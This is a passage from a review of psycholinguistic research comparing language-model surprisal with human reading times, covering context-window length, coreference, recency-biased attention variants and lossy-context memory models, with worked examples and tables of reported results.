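They first computed surprisal directly from counts of word sequences in six text collections, which ranged from tens of billions to trillions of tokens. On the Provo corpus, surprisal based on single words or pairs correlated most strongly with reading times. The correlation weakened as the sequences got longer, and for these longer sequences it was weaker still when the counts came from larger collections.

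Next they followed neural models through training. At each saved stage they correlated the model's surprisal with the n-gram surprisal and with reading time, then checked whether the two correlations rose and fell together. The models were ten Pythia transformers (14 million to 12 billion parameters), two sizes of an open copy of GPT-2, and 22 Gemstone transformers (50 million to 2 billion). The table shows how closely the two correlations moved together for gaze duration, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

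| Corpus | Models | Single words | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provo | Pythia | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Provo | Open GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Provo | Gemstone | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| GECO | Pythia | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GECO | Open GPT-2 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| GECO | Gemstone | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

In every row, the fit tracked resemblance to word pairs most closely. Michaelov and Levy conclude that low-order n-grams shape reading times, and that large models fit worse because they learn more complicated statistics. They support this with an argument about timing. The eyes usually stay on a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs at least 110 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement. The reader therefore decides to leave a word at most about 450 milliseconds after first looking at the previous one. The brain is then still in the middle of its N400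 response to the previous word and has probably not fitted it into the sentence. Counting familiar sequences requires only that the reader has recognised the words.

The correlations in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare curves over training, and neighbouring stages of the same model are nearly identical. More seriously, the study did not control for word length or frequency in its correlations with reading time, which may be why single-word counts did as well as pairs in the first experiment.

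The Pythia results still suggest that word frequency alone does not explain the fit to reading times. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026), surprisal from the 70-million-parameter Pythia resembled word frequency most closely after about 268 million tokens of training. Fit to reading times typically peaks much later, at around two billion tokens, and the Pythia models most resemble pair and triple counts at about the same point.

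Michaelov and Levy accept that distant words affect reading in sentences written to be difficult, but argue that ordinary text contains too few such cases for the effect to show. The result from the Chinese novel described earlier, on which a large model kept nearly all its fit, remains a problem for their account. At their best, the neural models also correlated slightly better with reading times than the n-gram counts did. This may be because they smooth the counts better, or because they capture something else, such as whether nearby words are related in meaning.

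### Windows longer than a sentence

These results suggest that distant context has little effect on readers, or at least on their eye movements. Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern once the window extends beyond the sentence, in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference during Sentence Comprehension*. They ran the four sizes of GPT-2 on four English datasets with 28 context windows, from 1 to 1,023 tokens.

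| Dataset | Average text length in tokens | Reading measures |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | 1,237 | self-paced reading, Maze |
| OneStop | 751 | first fixation, gaze duration, total fixation time |
| Brown | 707 | self-paced reading |
| Provo | 60 | first fixation, gaze duration, total fixation time |

Their baseline included each word's length, position in the text, and frequency estimated from about 33 billion tokens, plus the length and frequency of the two preceding words. For most measures, the fit reached a small peak with a window of 2 to 4 tokens, dipped as the window grew towards 20, then rose to its highest level at roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens. The researchers found the same pattern in the self-paced reading data from Natural Stories using GPT-Neo, GPT-J and OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters.

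The small early peak reproduces the 2022 result. Windows within a sentence rarely exceed 20 tokens, so Kuribayashi and colleagues' curve stopped near the bottom of the dip. This suggests that readers' expectations depend on both the last few words and the topic of the whole text, and that a single cut-off can capture only one of the two.

Compared with a two-token window, the full context reliably improved GPT-2's fit to human reading at ordinary nouns, numbers, verbs, auxiliaries and prepositions. It lowered surprisal most at proper names, but the fit there did not reliably improve. This agrees with the earlier finding that large models predict names too well.

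### Replacing names with pronouns

Kajikawa and colleagues suspected that long windows help because they let the model track who and what the text is about. To test this, they changed the context given to the model but used the same human reading times. An automatic system found every person or thing that a text mentions more than once, and a language model replaced those mentions with pronouns. In a story that mentions "the violinist" several times, for instance, each mention in GPT-2's context would become "she". When the researchers computed the surprisal of "violinist" itself, they put the original word back, so only the preceding text was different.

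A control version replaced the people and things that each text mentions only once. It changed about as many tokens (21,640, against 22,695) but left the chains of repeated mentions intact. To check that both versions were still understandable, the researchers had a language model answer 60 questions about the Natural Stories texts. It answered all 60 correctly with the original texts, 55 with the repeated mentions replaced, and 54 with the control.

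Replacing the repeated mentions made almost no difference with windows of up to about 10 tokens. At the longest window, it reduced how much GPT-2 small's surprisal improved the regression, with reductions ranging from 16.5 percent (first fixation in Provo) to 42.4 percent (gaze duration in OneStop). Kajikawa and colleagues summarise this as a loss of 20 to 40 percent of the long window's advantage. On the three datasets with longer texts, the loss was significantly greater than in the control version. On Provo the two versions did not differ, so the 16.5 percent loss there is little evidence about the effect of repeated mentions.

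It is less certain whether the rest reflects an understanding of who is who. Replacing "the violinist" with "she" hides the person's identity, but it also removes the word "violinist" from the context. A transformer can predict a word's second appearance by copying the first, without tracking people. The control cannot rule this out because it removes only words for things that the text never mentions again. Replacing each repeated mention with a different but equally clear description, such as "the musician", would separate the two explanations better.

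In either case, the result shows a limit to how well a model with a short memory can predict reading. Repeated passages support Oh and Linzen's concern that transformers retain earlier words too exactly. But in ordinary stories and articles, a model that keeps earlier mentions in memory predicts reading times better than one that doesn't.

### Why the best window differs

Text length accounts for much of the disagreement. A 500-token window can help only if the text is that long, and Provo, with the shortest texts, showed the weakest benefit from long windows. The 2022 study excluded earlier sentences by design. Kajikawa and colleagues left out Dundee because it has only ten readers and is not public, so the two studies have no corpus in common. We don't know whether the editorials in Dundee would show the second rise.

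Length does not explain a result from Spanish, though. *From Exposure to Expectation* (Portillo López, 2026) compared surprisal from mGPT, a multilingual transformer, with the fixations of 45 Chilean adults reading 12 short factual passages. Adding surprisal to regressions that controlled for word length and frequency reduced the deviance by 167.7 when the model saw the whole passage, by 106.7 with the last twenty words, 70.9 with ten, 51.9 with five and 37.8 with three. The improvement shrank with each cut in context. The study did not try one- or two-word windows, where an early peak might have appeared, but going by the English and Japanese results, three words should still have done better than ten.

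One difference is the reading measure. Portillo López used total fixation time, which later words can influence. Kajikawa and colleagues' early peak was clearest in first fixations and in larger models, and it was missing from the Maze data. This is roughly what Michaelov and Levy's timing argument predicts, because readers have little time to use distant context in a quick first glance but plenty when making a deliberate choice in the Maze task. It also matches the inner-layer results, in which the layers that use the least context fit first-pass reading well and the Maze task badly. The measure doesn't explain every difference, because gaze duration was best predicted with one word of context in Dundee and hundreds of tokens in OneStop.

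The studies also differ in how they control for word frequency. The two that found long windows best, in English and Spanish, controlled for the frequency of whole words. The 2022 study averaged the frequencies of word fragments, and the n-gram study had no frequency control. Poor control favours surprisal that resembles frequency, as surprisal from short windows does. Poor control probably inflated the advantage of short windows without creating it, since even with whole-word frequency in the baseline, Kajikawa and colleagues found an early peak and Goodkind and Bicknell found a bigram effect.

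Kajikawa and colleagues, however, used GPT-2 without the special training for short contexts, and the 2022 study found that ordinary models make short windows look slightly worse than they should. The small peak at 2 to 4 tokens might therefore be somewhat higher in a model trained for the task. Rerunning the Dundee and Japanese analyses with whole-word frequencies, windows that cross sentence boundaries and models trained on shortened contexts would show how much of the original gain remains.

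## Attention that weakens with distance or with intervening words

In most theories of memory, a word gradually becomes harder to retrieve as time passes or other words arrive, whereas a short context window makes each earlier word either fully available or completely absent. A transformer can reproduce this gradual loss if some earlier words' attention scores are lowered before softmax turns them into weights, which weakens the model's access to those words without deleting them. A penalty that grows with distance imitates decay, and one that depends on the intervening words imitates interference, at least roughly. Studies of such models have reached opposite conclusions about whether they predict reading better.

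### A penalty for distance

The best-known distance penalty is ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases". Press and colleagues designed it in 2022 so that transformers could handle texts longer than those in their training. It subtracts an amount from each score in proportion to distance:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(i-j)\right)$$

The distance *i* − *j* is the number of tokens from the earlier word *j* to the current word *i*. The slope *m* sets the strength of the penalty and stays fixed during training.

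Suppose one attention head has to find the subject when the network reaches "are" in "The key to the cabinets are". The table uses invented scores and omits the attention weight from "are" to itself.

| | The | key | to | the | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from "are" | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Score | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight without a penalty | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
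| Penalty with a slope of 1/4 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Score after the penalty | −1.25 | 1.00 | −0.75 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| Weight with a slope of 1/4 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Weight with a slope of 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

With a slope of 1/4, the head still favours "key" over "cabinets", but by a much smaller margin. With a slope of 1, it strongly favours "cabinets", the nearest noun, so a network relying on this head would often mistake "cabinets" for the subject, as readers sometimes do.

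Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a penalty that grows linearly with distance makes the weights decay exponentially. With a slope of 1/4, each extra token of distance multiplies a word's weight by about 0.78, which halves it about every three tokens, before the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

ALiBi gives each head in a layer its own slope. With four heads, the slopes are 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256, so the weights halve about every 3, 11, 44 and 177 tokens, respectively. At 100 tokens back, the first head's weight has fallen almost to zero, while the last head's weight is still at 68 percent. ALiBi therefore combines a very short memory with a fairly long one and is less restrictive than the formula suggests.

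### Two tests of a recency bias

In 2024, De Varda and Marelli added a different bias to GPT-2 after its training had finished. As Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025) write it in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers’ Fit to Reading Times*, the formula is

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\alpha\, e^{-\lambda (i-j)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

De Varda and Marelli tried many settings and chose α = 0.37 and λ = 82.86, which worked best for GPT-2 small on the Provo reading times. The bias improved the fit to reading times in three of six corpora and made the models worse at predicting text.

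With these settings, the formula as written treats a word 1 token back the same as a word 100 tokens back, so it does not describe a fading memory. The exponential term is 1 for the current word and about 10⁻³⁶ for the word before it, so it adds 0.37 to the current word's score and almost nothing to any other. The formula also multiplies all the original scores by 0.63, which evens out the attention weights. If the code followed the formula, any improvement came from flatter attention and more weight on the current word.

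Clark and colleagues tested both biases under stricter conditions. Their transformers had 2 layers, 4 heads per layer and 27 million parameters, and were trained on 2.1 billion tokens of the Pile, a large English text collection. Earlier work had found that models with this size and amount of training fit reading times well, so the standard transformer was a strong baseline. The researchers added each bias either after training or from the start of training, and summed the fit over 13 reading measures from six corpora.

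| Bias | When the researchers added it | Total fit |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 3,003 |
| De Varda and Marelli's | after training | 2,988 |
| De Varda and Marelli's | from the start | 2,948 |
| ALiBi | after training | 2,926 |
| ALiBi | from the start | 3,355 |

Only ALiBi applied during training helped. Its gain of 352, or about 12 percent, was significant on held-out data (p < 0.001). Presumably, a network can adapt to the penalty during training but performs poorly if the penalty is added after it has learned to use distant words.

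The gain is uneven across corpora. The next table adds up the measures within each one.

| Corpus | No bias | ALiBi from the start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 573 | 594 | 4% |
| Natural Stories | 582 | 643 | 10% |
| UCL | 317 | 338 | 7% |
| Dundee | 802 | 811 | 1% |
| GECO | 414 | 594 | 44% |
| Provo | 316 | 376 | 19% |

ALiBi improved all 13 measures at least slightly, but just over half of the total gain came from GECO. GECO counts twice in the total, once for first-pass times and once for go-past times on the same words. Without GECO, the gain is about 7 percent.

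Clark and colleagues then gave every head the same slope, trying seven values from 1/256 to 16. When the penalty was applied from the start of training, slopes of 1/4 and 1 did slightly better than no bias (3,032 and 3,028), and the other five did worse. All seven scored well below the 3,355 reached with mixed slopes. This fits poorly with interpreting ALiBi as human forgetting, since cognitive models usually assume one rate of decay.

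The researchers measured how much each head attended to certain linked words in Natural Stories. Heads with steep slopes attended most to a verb's arguments, such as its subject. For coreference, such as the link between "its" and "dog" in "The dog chased its tail", the second-layer head that attended most had a slope of 1/16. This fits the idea that different slopes suit links of different lengths, although a steep penalty favours nearby words by construction. In a conference talk, *Effects of Recency Bias on Transformers’ Predictions of Reading Times*, Clark and colleagues also suggested that mixed decay rates might approximate interference.

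The gain has two other possible explanations. One is that the models trained with a bias lacked rotary position embeddings, the standard model's method of encoding word order. This probably matters little, because the model with a uniform slope of 1/256 also lacked them, had only a weak penalty, and scored 2,992, close to the standard model. The other explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the gain may come from a better language model and not from a more human memory. ALiBi with mixed slopes also predicted the reading texts better than the standard model did, and among the other models in the study, better prediction generally went with better fit.

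### Better language learning, worse reading times

Thamma and Heilbron designed their decay to resemble human memory more closely. In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, they used the same decay for every head. It multiplies each attention weight, after softmax, by a retention value *B* that depends on the distance *d* in tokens:

$$B(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & d < E \\ 1 - \left(\dfrac{d-E+1}{n-E}\right)^{1/(e\alpha)} & E \le d < n \end{cases}$$

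Here *n* is the length of the context, α sets the strength of the decay and *e* is Euler's number. *E* is the size of a buffer in which memory is perfect, modelled on the brief sensory store that holds the last few sounds or images. With α = 2, *E* = 10 and an assumed context of 256 tokens, a word keeps all its weight up to 9 tokens back, 64 percent at 10 tokens, 44 percent at 20 and 28 percent at 50.

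They trained transformers with 13.7 million parameters on BabyLM, a text collection that imitates the amount and kind of language children encounter. One version has 10 million words, roughly what a child encounters in the first two to five years, and the other has 100 million. For each condition they trained ten pairs of networks. The networks in each pair had the same starting values and saw the same text in the same order, so they differed only in memory.

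Without the buffer, decay made the networks worse at predicting text. They misspelled words, apparently because they lost the earlier fragments of the word they were writing. With a buffer of 5 to 10 tokens, decay improved their predictions and raised their scores on BLiMP, a grammar test that checks whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. The table shows the average change from perfect to fading memory, with a buffer of 10 tokens.

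| Measure | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen BabyLM text (lower is better) | −0.014 | −0.021 |
| BLiMP accuracy (percentage points) | +1.0 | +2.3 |
| Fit to Natural Stories | −176 | −98 |
| Fit to Dundee | −17 | −18 |

All of these changes were statistically significant. The improvement in loss was small, equivalent to one or two percent in perplexity and about as large as the difference between two random starting points, but it appeared consistently across pairs. The fit to reading times was still worse when a separate baseline for each distinct word replaced the controls for word length and frequency.

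The result is surprising because, at this scale, models that predict text better usually fit human reading better too. Thamma and Heilbron tested the two standard explanations for exceptions. The first is that models stop resembling readers after about two billion tokens of training. Thamma and Heilbron trained their networks on far less text, so this cannot be the cause.

The second explanation is that good models remember rare words and names too well. If so, the errors should be concentrated on rare words, and the regressions should predict reading times that are too short for them. The errors were concentrated on rare words in both corpora, but the extra error did not come mainly from predicted reading times that were too short. Fading memory seems to hurt predictions for rare words in some other way.

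Thamma and Heilbron did not test whether a mismatch between their texts could explain their results. They measured text prediction on BabyLM, where 56 percent of the text is transcribed speech, and reading times on stories and newspaper editorials. Predicting children's conversation may require little distant context, while predicting a long story requires more. A fading memory could therefore improve prediction on BabyLM but worsen it on the texts that people read. This would agree with Kajikawa and colleagues' finding that long contexts help GPT-2 predict reading times partly because texts mention the same people and things repeatedly. Comparing the models' perplexity on the reading texts would show whether there is a paradox to explain.

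### Penalties that depend on the words in between

Bu and colleagues put these ideas into one experiment. They compared a standard transformer with ALiBi and three other kinds of attention. The first, window attention, is a hard version of a distance limit:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=i-N+1}^{i} e^{s_{im}}} \quad \text{for } j > i-N$$

Here *s* is the ordinary attention score. The sum covers only the current token and the *N* − 1 tokens before it, and earlier tokens get a weight of zero. This differs from truncating the input because the limit applies to each layer separately. With *N* = 5, the second layer can attend to a token four positions back, whose representation already includes information from four positions before that. Two layers therefore reach 8 tokens back, and four layers reach 16.

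The second, the Forgetting Transformer, comes from Lin and colleagues (2025). It gives every word a forget gate *f* between 0 and 1, which the network computes from its representation of that word:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \sum_{k=j+1}^{i} \log f_k\right)$$

Adding the logarithms of the gates before softmax is the same as multiplying the weights by the gates. Suppose that in "The key to the cabinets are", the gates are 0.95 for "to" and "the" and 0.5 for "cabinets". The gate of "are" affects all the earlier words equally, so it doesn't change their relative weights. "Key" keeps 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5, or 45 percent, of its weight. If a word with a gate of 0.95 replaced "cabinets", "key" would keep 86 percent, even though its distance from "are" would be the same.

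The third is stick-breaking attention, from Tan and colleagues (2025). The network starts with a fixed supply of attention, like a stick, and works backwards through the text, breaking off a piece for each word:

$$a_{ij} = g_{ij} \prod_{j<k<i} (1 - g_{ik}), \qquad g_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose *g* is 0.4 for "cabinets", 0.05 for "the" and "to", and 0.8 for "key". "Cabinets" gets 0.4 of the attention, which leaves 0.6. After "the" and "to", 0.54 is left, and "key" gets 0.8 of that, or 0.43. If "cabinets" matched the query less well and had a *g* of 0.1, "key" would get 0.65.

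Bu and colleagues treat both stick-breaking attention and the Forgetting Transformer's gate as versions of interference, but stick-breaking attention is closer to cue-based retrieval, because "cabinets" weakens attention to "key" only to the extent that "cabinets" matches the query from "are". The Forgetting Transformer's gate depends on "cabinets" alone, so it blocks access to everything before that word regardless of the query. Bu and colleagues describe all the mechanisms as proxies for cognitive theories, since engineers designed them to improve language models.

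### Six settings and no significant gain

Bu and colleagues used windows of 2, 3 and 5 tokens, which made seven models in total. They trained each model in two sizes (two layers with four heads and four layers with six heads), on three training sets (10 million words of BabyLM, 100 million words of BabyLM and 2 billion tokens of the Pile), and with three random seeds, which gave 126 networks. They measured the fit to reading times on the six English corpora described at the start, and compared the models separately for each of the six combinations of size and training set.

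No mechanism fit reading times significantly better than standard attention in any setting, and window attention was significantly worse in all six. ALiBi did better than the standard model in only two settings, both with four layers, and did worse in every two-layer setting. Either the Forgetting Transformer or stick-breaking attention scored best in five of the six settings. The Forgetting Transformer did better than ALiBi in every setting and stick-breaking attention did so in four, but these differences were not significant either.

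The gaps in total fit are small. A two-layer Forgetting Transformer trained on 10 million words with one particular seed scored 480, and the matching standard model scored 458. Training both models for twice as long raised neither score, so too little training does not seem to explain the null result. The Forgetting Transformer had a clearer advantage in grammar, scoring 63 percent on BLiMP against the standard model's 55 percent.

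The choice of statistical test matters a good deal here. Bu and colleagues let the difference between two models vary from reader to reader and from text to text, so a mechanism had to help fairly consistently for its effect to be significant. *What Transformer Attention Mechanism Provides the Best Fit for Human Reading Times?*, an undated abstract that appears to describe an earlier stage of this work, instead used a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the two models' scores for each item and counts how often the resulting difference is as large as the real one. Many of the differences from the standard model were significant under this test, and the abstract concluded that interference-based attention improves the fit to reading times. The regressions also changed between the two versions, so the test may not fully explain why the results differ.

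The abstract reported that the Forgetting Transformer and stick-breaking attention fit reading times better than their perplexity would predict. In the later paper, perplexity accounts for more of the differences between models, with a correlation of −0.92 instead of −0.69, so there is less left for human-like memory to explain.

The five-out-of-six result is still interesting because the effect goes in the same direction across different sizes and training texts. But all six settings use the same readers and reading texts, so they are not independent tests, and a quirk of those data would affect all of them.

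### Memory that changes during training

Children's memory grows as they learn to speak. In 1990, the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that this helps them, because a limited memory directs them to small, local patterns first. Bu and colleagues tested the idea with what they call memory curricula, in which the strength of the penalty changes during training. They applied this to ALiBi and the Forgetting Transformer. Each penalty is multiplied by a factor that shrinks or grows with every pass through the training text:

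- **Less-to-More** starts at full strength and keeps 60 percent of the penalty after each pass. By the fourth pass 22 percent remains, and by the tenth about 1 percent.
- **More-to-Less** runs the other way, from about 1 percent up to full strength.

The names refer to the amount of memory, so a Less-to-More model ends up close to a standard transformer. The results below are averages over the four BabyLM settings.

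Relaxing the penalty during training improved the Forgetting Transformer's grammar scores. From the fourth pass through the training data onward, its Less-to-More version scored higher on BLiMP than any model with a fixed penalty. Neither schedule improved ALiBi's BLiMP scores, although the earlier study that introduced Less-to-More had found such a gain. By the end of training, no model with a changing penalty predicted reading times better than its fixed counterpart.

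For the Forgetting Transformer, Less-to-More also fit reading times better than More-to-Less. This is odd if a model needs limited memory while reading, because only the More-to-Less model ends training with the full penalty. That model may have learned to rely on distant words early in training and then lost access to them, much as Clark and colleagues' models did worse when ALiBi was added only after training.

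The comparison between grammar scores is not entirely fair. Bu and colleagues tested the changing models after every pass but the fixed models only after the last one, so they would have missed any fixed model that scored best earlier.

### Strong gains on a small dataset

Madhyastha and Adamcova (2026), in *Working Memory Constraints Scaffold Learning in Transformers under Data Scarcity*, report much larger gains than any of these studies. They trained networks with the design of GPT-2 small from scratch on 10 and 100 million words of BabyLM, with several kinds of attention:

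- windows of 4, 5, 7 and 9 tokens, based on classic estimates of how many items people can hold in memory
- De Varda and Marelli's bias, with the same settings
- a logistic decay, which keeps 94 percent of a word's weight at 5 tokens, half at 12 and 4 percent at 20 (counting the current token as 1)
- biases towards the start of the text, the end of the text or both, since people remember the first and last items of a list best

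After 10 million words, the models with windows scored around 68 percent on BLiMP, against about 61 percent for the standard model. After 100 million words, the gap had nearly closed: the best model with a window scored 72.3 percent and the standard model 71.1 percent.

The human data were reading times and EEG responses, averaged over readers, for what the paper reports as 1,725 sentences. When the models were trained on 10 million words, surprisal from the standard model improved the log-likelihood by about 3.2 on average. Windows of 7 and 9 tokens nearly doubled this improvement, as did biases towards the start or the end of the text. At 100 million words, the differences between models were much smaller, and all the models with constraints fit the human data less well than they had at 10 million. The paper says in one place that the standard model's fit rose slightly and in another that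 it fell.

The result for the bias towards the start suggests that much of the variation in fit may come from chance differences between training runs. The model with this bias fits the data nearly twice as well as the standard model, but the bias would hardly change the attention weights unless training greatly strengthened it. For a 20-word sentence, the formula initially adds about 0.04 to the score of the first word and about 0.015 to that of the last. Madhyastha and Adamcova do not report repeating the training with different random seeds, and they test the differences in BLiMP scores for significance but not the differences in fit.

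Their windows are also much less restrictive than they look, because each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers can pass information a few tokens further along, as in Bu and colleagues' networks.

| Study | Window | Layers | Furthest reach in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bu and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bu and colleagues | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Bu and colleagues | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Madhyastha and Adamcova | 4 | 12 | 36 |
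| Madhyastha and Adamcova | 9 | 12 | 96 |

A 12-layer network with an attention window of 9 can pass information across almost any sentence. This could explain why windows helped Madhyastha and Adamcova's models but hurt those of Bu and colleagues, the only ones that lost access to most of the sentence.

### Why the results disagree

Clark and colleagues disagree with Thamma and Heilbron less than the papers' titles suggest. Thamma and Heilbron used one rate of decay for all heads. When Clark and colleagues did the same with ALiBi, most of the slopes they tried also fit worse than standard attention. They found a clear gain only with a mixture of slopes that included some heads with slow decay, which Thamma and Heilbron's model did not have. Thamma and Heilbron argue that ALiBi is hard to compare with human memory because its biases are "trainable" and span many tokens. The point about span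 is fair, but the slopes in Clark and colleagues' models were fixed.

It is harder to reconcile Clark and colleagues with Bu and colleagues. Both trained two-layer transformers with four heads on about 2 billion tokens of the Pile and tested them on the same six corpora, yet ALiBi improved the fit in one study and reduced it in the other. Several differences could be responsible:

| | Clark and colleagues | Bu and colleagues |
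|---|---|---|
| Design of the standard model | Pythia | OPT |
| Passes through the training text | 1 | 10 |
| Longest context in training | 2,048 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Longest reading time kept (self-paced) | 3,000 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Controls for the previous word | whether the reader fixated it (eye tracking) | the same, plus its length, frequency and reading time |
| Significance test | permutation test over all corpora together | differences may vary by reader and text |

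The number of passes could matter because the models that fit reading times best were usually trained on about two billion tokens. Bu and colleagues' networks went through that amount ten times, so they may have passed the point of best fit, although repeated text is not the same as new text. The controls could matter because Clark and colleagues controlled for the previous word's surprisal but not its frequency, so part of the benefit from surprisal may have been an effect of frequency. Neither difference alone explains why ALiBi would help in one setup and hurt in the other.

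Clark and colleagues' test shows that their gain is too large to be noise across the words in these corpora, but not that other readers or texts would produce the same gain. This is a concern because half the gain comes from 14 people reading one novel. Bu and colleagues' test is designed to take this concern into account. Riccio and Maturo's small effect of settling depth disappeared in the same way when they treated their corpora as a sample.

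The two studies that averaged over readers, De Varda and Marelli's and Madhyastha and Adamcova's, reported gains. Clark and colleagues did not average, and they suggest this difference as one reason they could not reproduce De Varda and Marelli's result. Averaging removes much of the variation between readers, which makes small effects easier to detect, but it also hides whether most readers show them.

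Most of the corpora in these studies are ordinary prose, such as novels and newspaper editorials. Natural Stories is an exception because it contains rare syntactic constructions, which may put more strain on memory. Clark and colleagues, Thamma and Heilbron, and Bu and colleagues all used it, but none measured the fit at those constructions separately. A penalty could considerably improve predictions at verbs separated from their subjects by a long clause and still barely change the fit over a whole corpus. The results are therefore better evidence about average reading than about the cases where memory is supposed to matter most.

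## Models that forget words or store them imprecisely

A distance penalty weakens a transformer's access to earlier words, so it predicts from what remains available. Readers can also fill in words they have forgotten. Someone who remembers "report", "doctor", "annoyed" and "patient" but has lost the small words in between can guess them from knowledge of English, though sometimes wrongly. Some researchers have built this kind of guessing into language models. They also set a limit on how much a model can remember, and the model learns to keep the words that help it predict the text that follows.

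### Surprisal from an imperfect memory

The theory behind this work comes from Futrell, Gibson and Levy (2020), in *Lossy-Context Surprisal*. They assume that a reader never has the true context *c*, only a memory *r* that may have lost part of it. The difficulty of a word *w* is its surprisal given that memory, averaged over the memories that the context could leave behind:

$$D(w \mid c) \propto \mathbb{E}_{r \sim M(c)}\big[-\log p(w \mid r)\big], \qquad p(w \mid r) = \sum_{c'} p(c' \mid r)\, p(w \mid c')$$

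*M* is the process that turns contexts into memories. In the second formula, the reader considers every context *c′* that could have produced the memory, weights each by how plausible it is, and combines their predictions. By Bayes' rule, a context is more plausible the more common it is in the language and the more often it would produce this memory.

In "Bob threw the old trash that had been in the kitchen all week out", ordinary surprisal predicts that "out" gets easier to read as the object gets longer, because the extra words rule out other continuations. But English speakers find the long version awkward. Suppose a reader has forgotten "threw" and the other words leave only three plausible verbs (an invented number).

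| Verb the reader might infer | Probability of the verb | Probability of "out" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| threw | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.1000 |
| smelled | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| noticed | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

The products sum to about 0.1, so "out" has a surprisal of 3.3 bits for a reader who has forgotten "threw". A reader who remembers "threw" gives "out" a probability of 0.5, which is a surprisal of 1 bit. If readers forget "threw" 10% of the time when the object is short and 60% of the time when it is long, the average surprisal is 1.2 bits in the short sentence and 2.4 bits in the long one. Distance therefore makes "out" harder to read, although memory affects reading only through word probabilities.

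If a reader forgets all of the preceding context, a word's surprisal depends only on its frequency. If the reader forgets part of it, the word's difficulty falls on average between that value and its ordinary surprisal. Futrell and colleagues point out that this would explain why word frequency improves predictions of reading time even when a regression already includes surprisal. If distant words are also harder to remember than near ones, that would explain Goodkind and Bicknell's finding that readers rely heavily on the previous word.

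Another consequence is that readers reconstruct unusual contexts less accurately than common ones. English and French readers tend to lose track of how many verbs are due in sentences with several nested clauses. German and Dutch readers do not make this error in their own languages, but they do when they read English. A fixed memory capacity cannot easily explain this difference. Futrell and colleagues argue that clauses ending in a verb are common in German and Dutch, so readers of those languages can restore them from an imperfect memory of the sentence.

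Wrong guesses can also slow reading more than simple forgetting can. A reader who has confidently reconstructed the wrong sentence may give the next word a probability far below its frequency. This is possible because the in-between result holds only on average.

### Learning which words to keep

In their calculations, Futrell and colleagues used simple kinds of noise, such as erasing words at a constant rate. Hahn, Futrell and colleagues (2022), in *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure*, let a neural network learn what to erase. Their model computes a word's surprisal in four steps:

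1. For each of the previous 20 words, a small network gives the probability that the word is still in memory, based on which word it is and how many words have come since.
2. The model keeps or drops each word at random with that probability and puts a placeholder where a word is missing.
3. It generates possible original contexts and weights them by how probable GPT-2 finds them and how likely they were to leave this memory.
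4. It averages GPT-2's predictions for the next word over those contexts.

The researchers trained the small network on English Wikipedia to minimize average surprisal, with a cap on the average number of words it could keep. They did not use reading times in training. The network learned to keep recent words and rare words, and to drop older, common ones. A reader can usually restore "the" or "that" from context, but not "diplomat", so keeping "diplomat" is a better use of limited memory. People also remember recent and rare words better.

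The guesses come from the medium-sized GPT-2, which has 345 million parameters. The limit therefore restricts the model's memory of the sentence but not its knowledge of the language, which may include facts that a typical reader would not know.

### Nested sentences

Hahn and colleagues tested the model on sentences with clauses inside clauses, and measured reading time at the last verb, "was":

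- one clause: "The report was surprising"
- two clauses: "The report that the doctor annoyed the patient was surprising"
- three clauses: "The report that the doctor who the diplomat mistrusted annoyed the patient was surprising"

A reader with perfect memory should find "was" easy in the longer sentences, because the subject "the report" still needs a verb. A reader who has forgotten "that" may instead reconstruct the sentence so far as "The report by the doctor annoyed the patient", which is already complete, and be surprised by another verb.

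Readers are more likely to make this mistake with some words than with others. "Fact" is followed by "that" about 70 percent of the time, and "report" only about 0.7 percent. Readers are therefore unlikely to reconstruct "The fact by the doctor", and "was" should be easier to read when the sentence begins with "The fact" than with "The report". Changing "annoyed" to "cured" should also make "was" easier, since a report can annoy a patient but not cure one. The prediction for "fact" and "report" reverses in the one-clause sentence, because a reader who sees "The fact" expects "that" rather than "was".

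The researchers used the Maze task, with 100 participants in the first experiment and 200 in the second. The table gives the change in response time at "was", in milliseconds.

| Change to the sentence | GPT-2 surprisal predicts | Lossy-context model predicts | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three clauses instead of two | no slowdown | slower | +217 | +337 |
| "fact" instead of "report", one clause | slower | slower | +297 | +193 |
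| "fact" instead of "report", two or three clauses | no effect | faster | −166 | −105 |
| "annoyed" instead of "cured" | no effect | slower | not tested | +96 |

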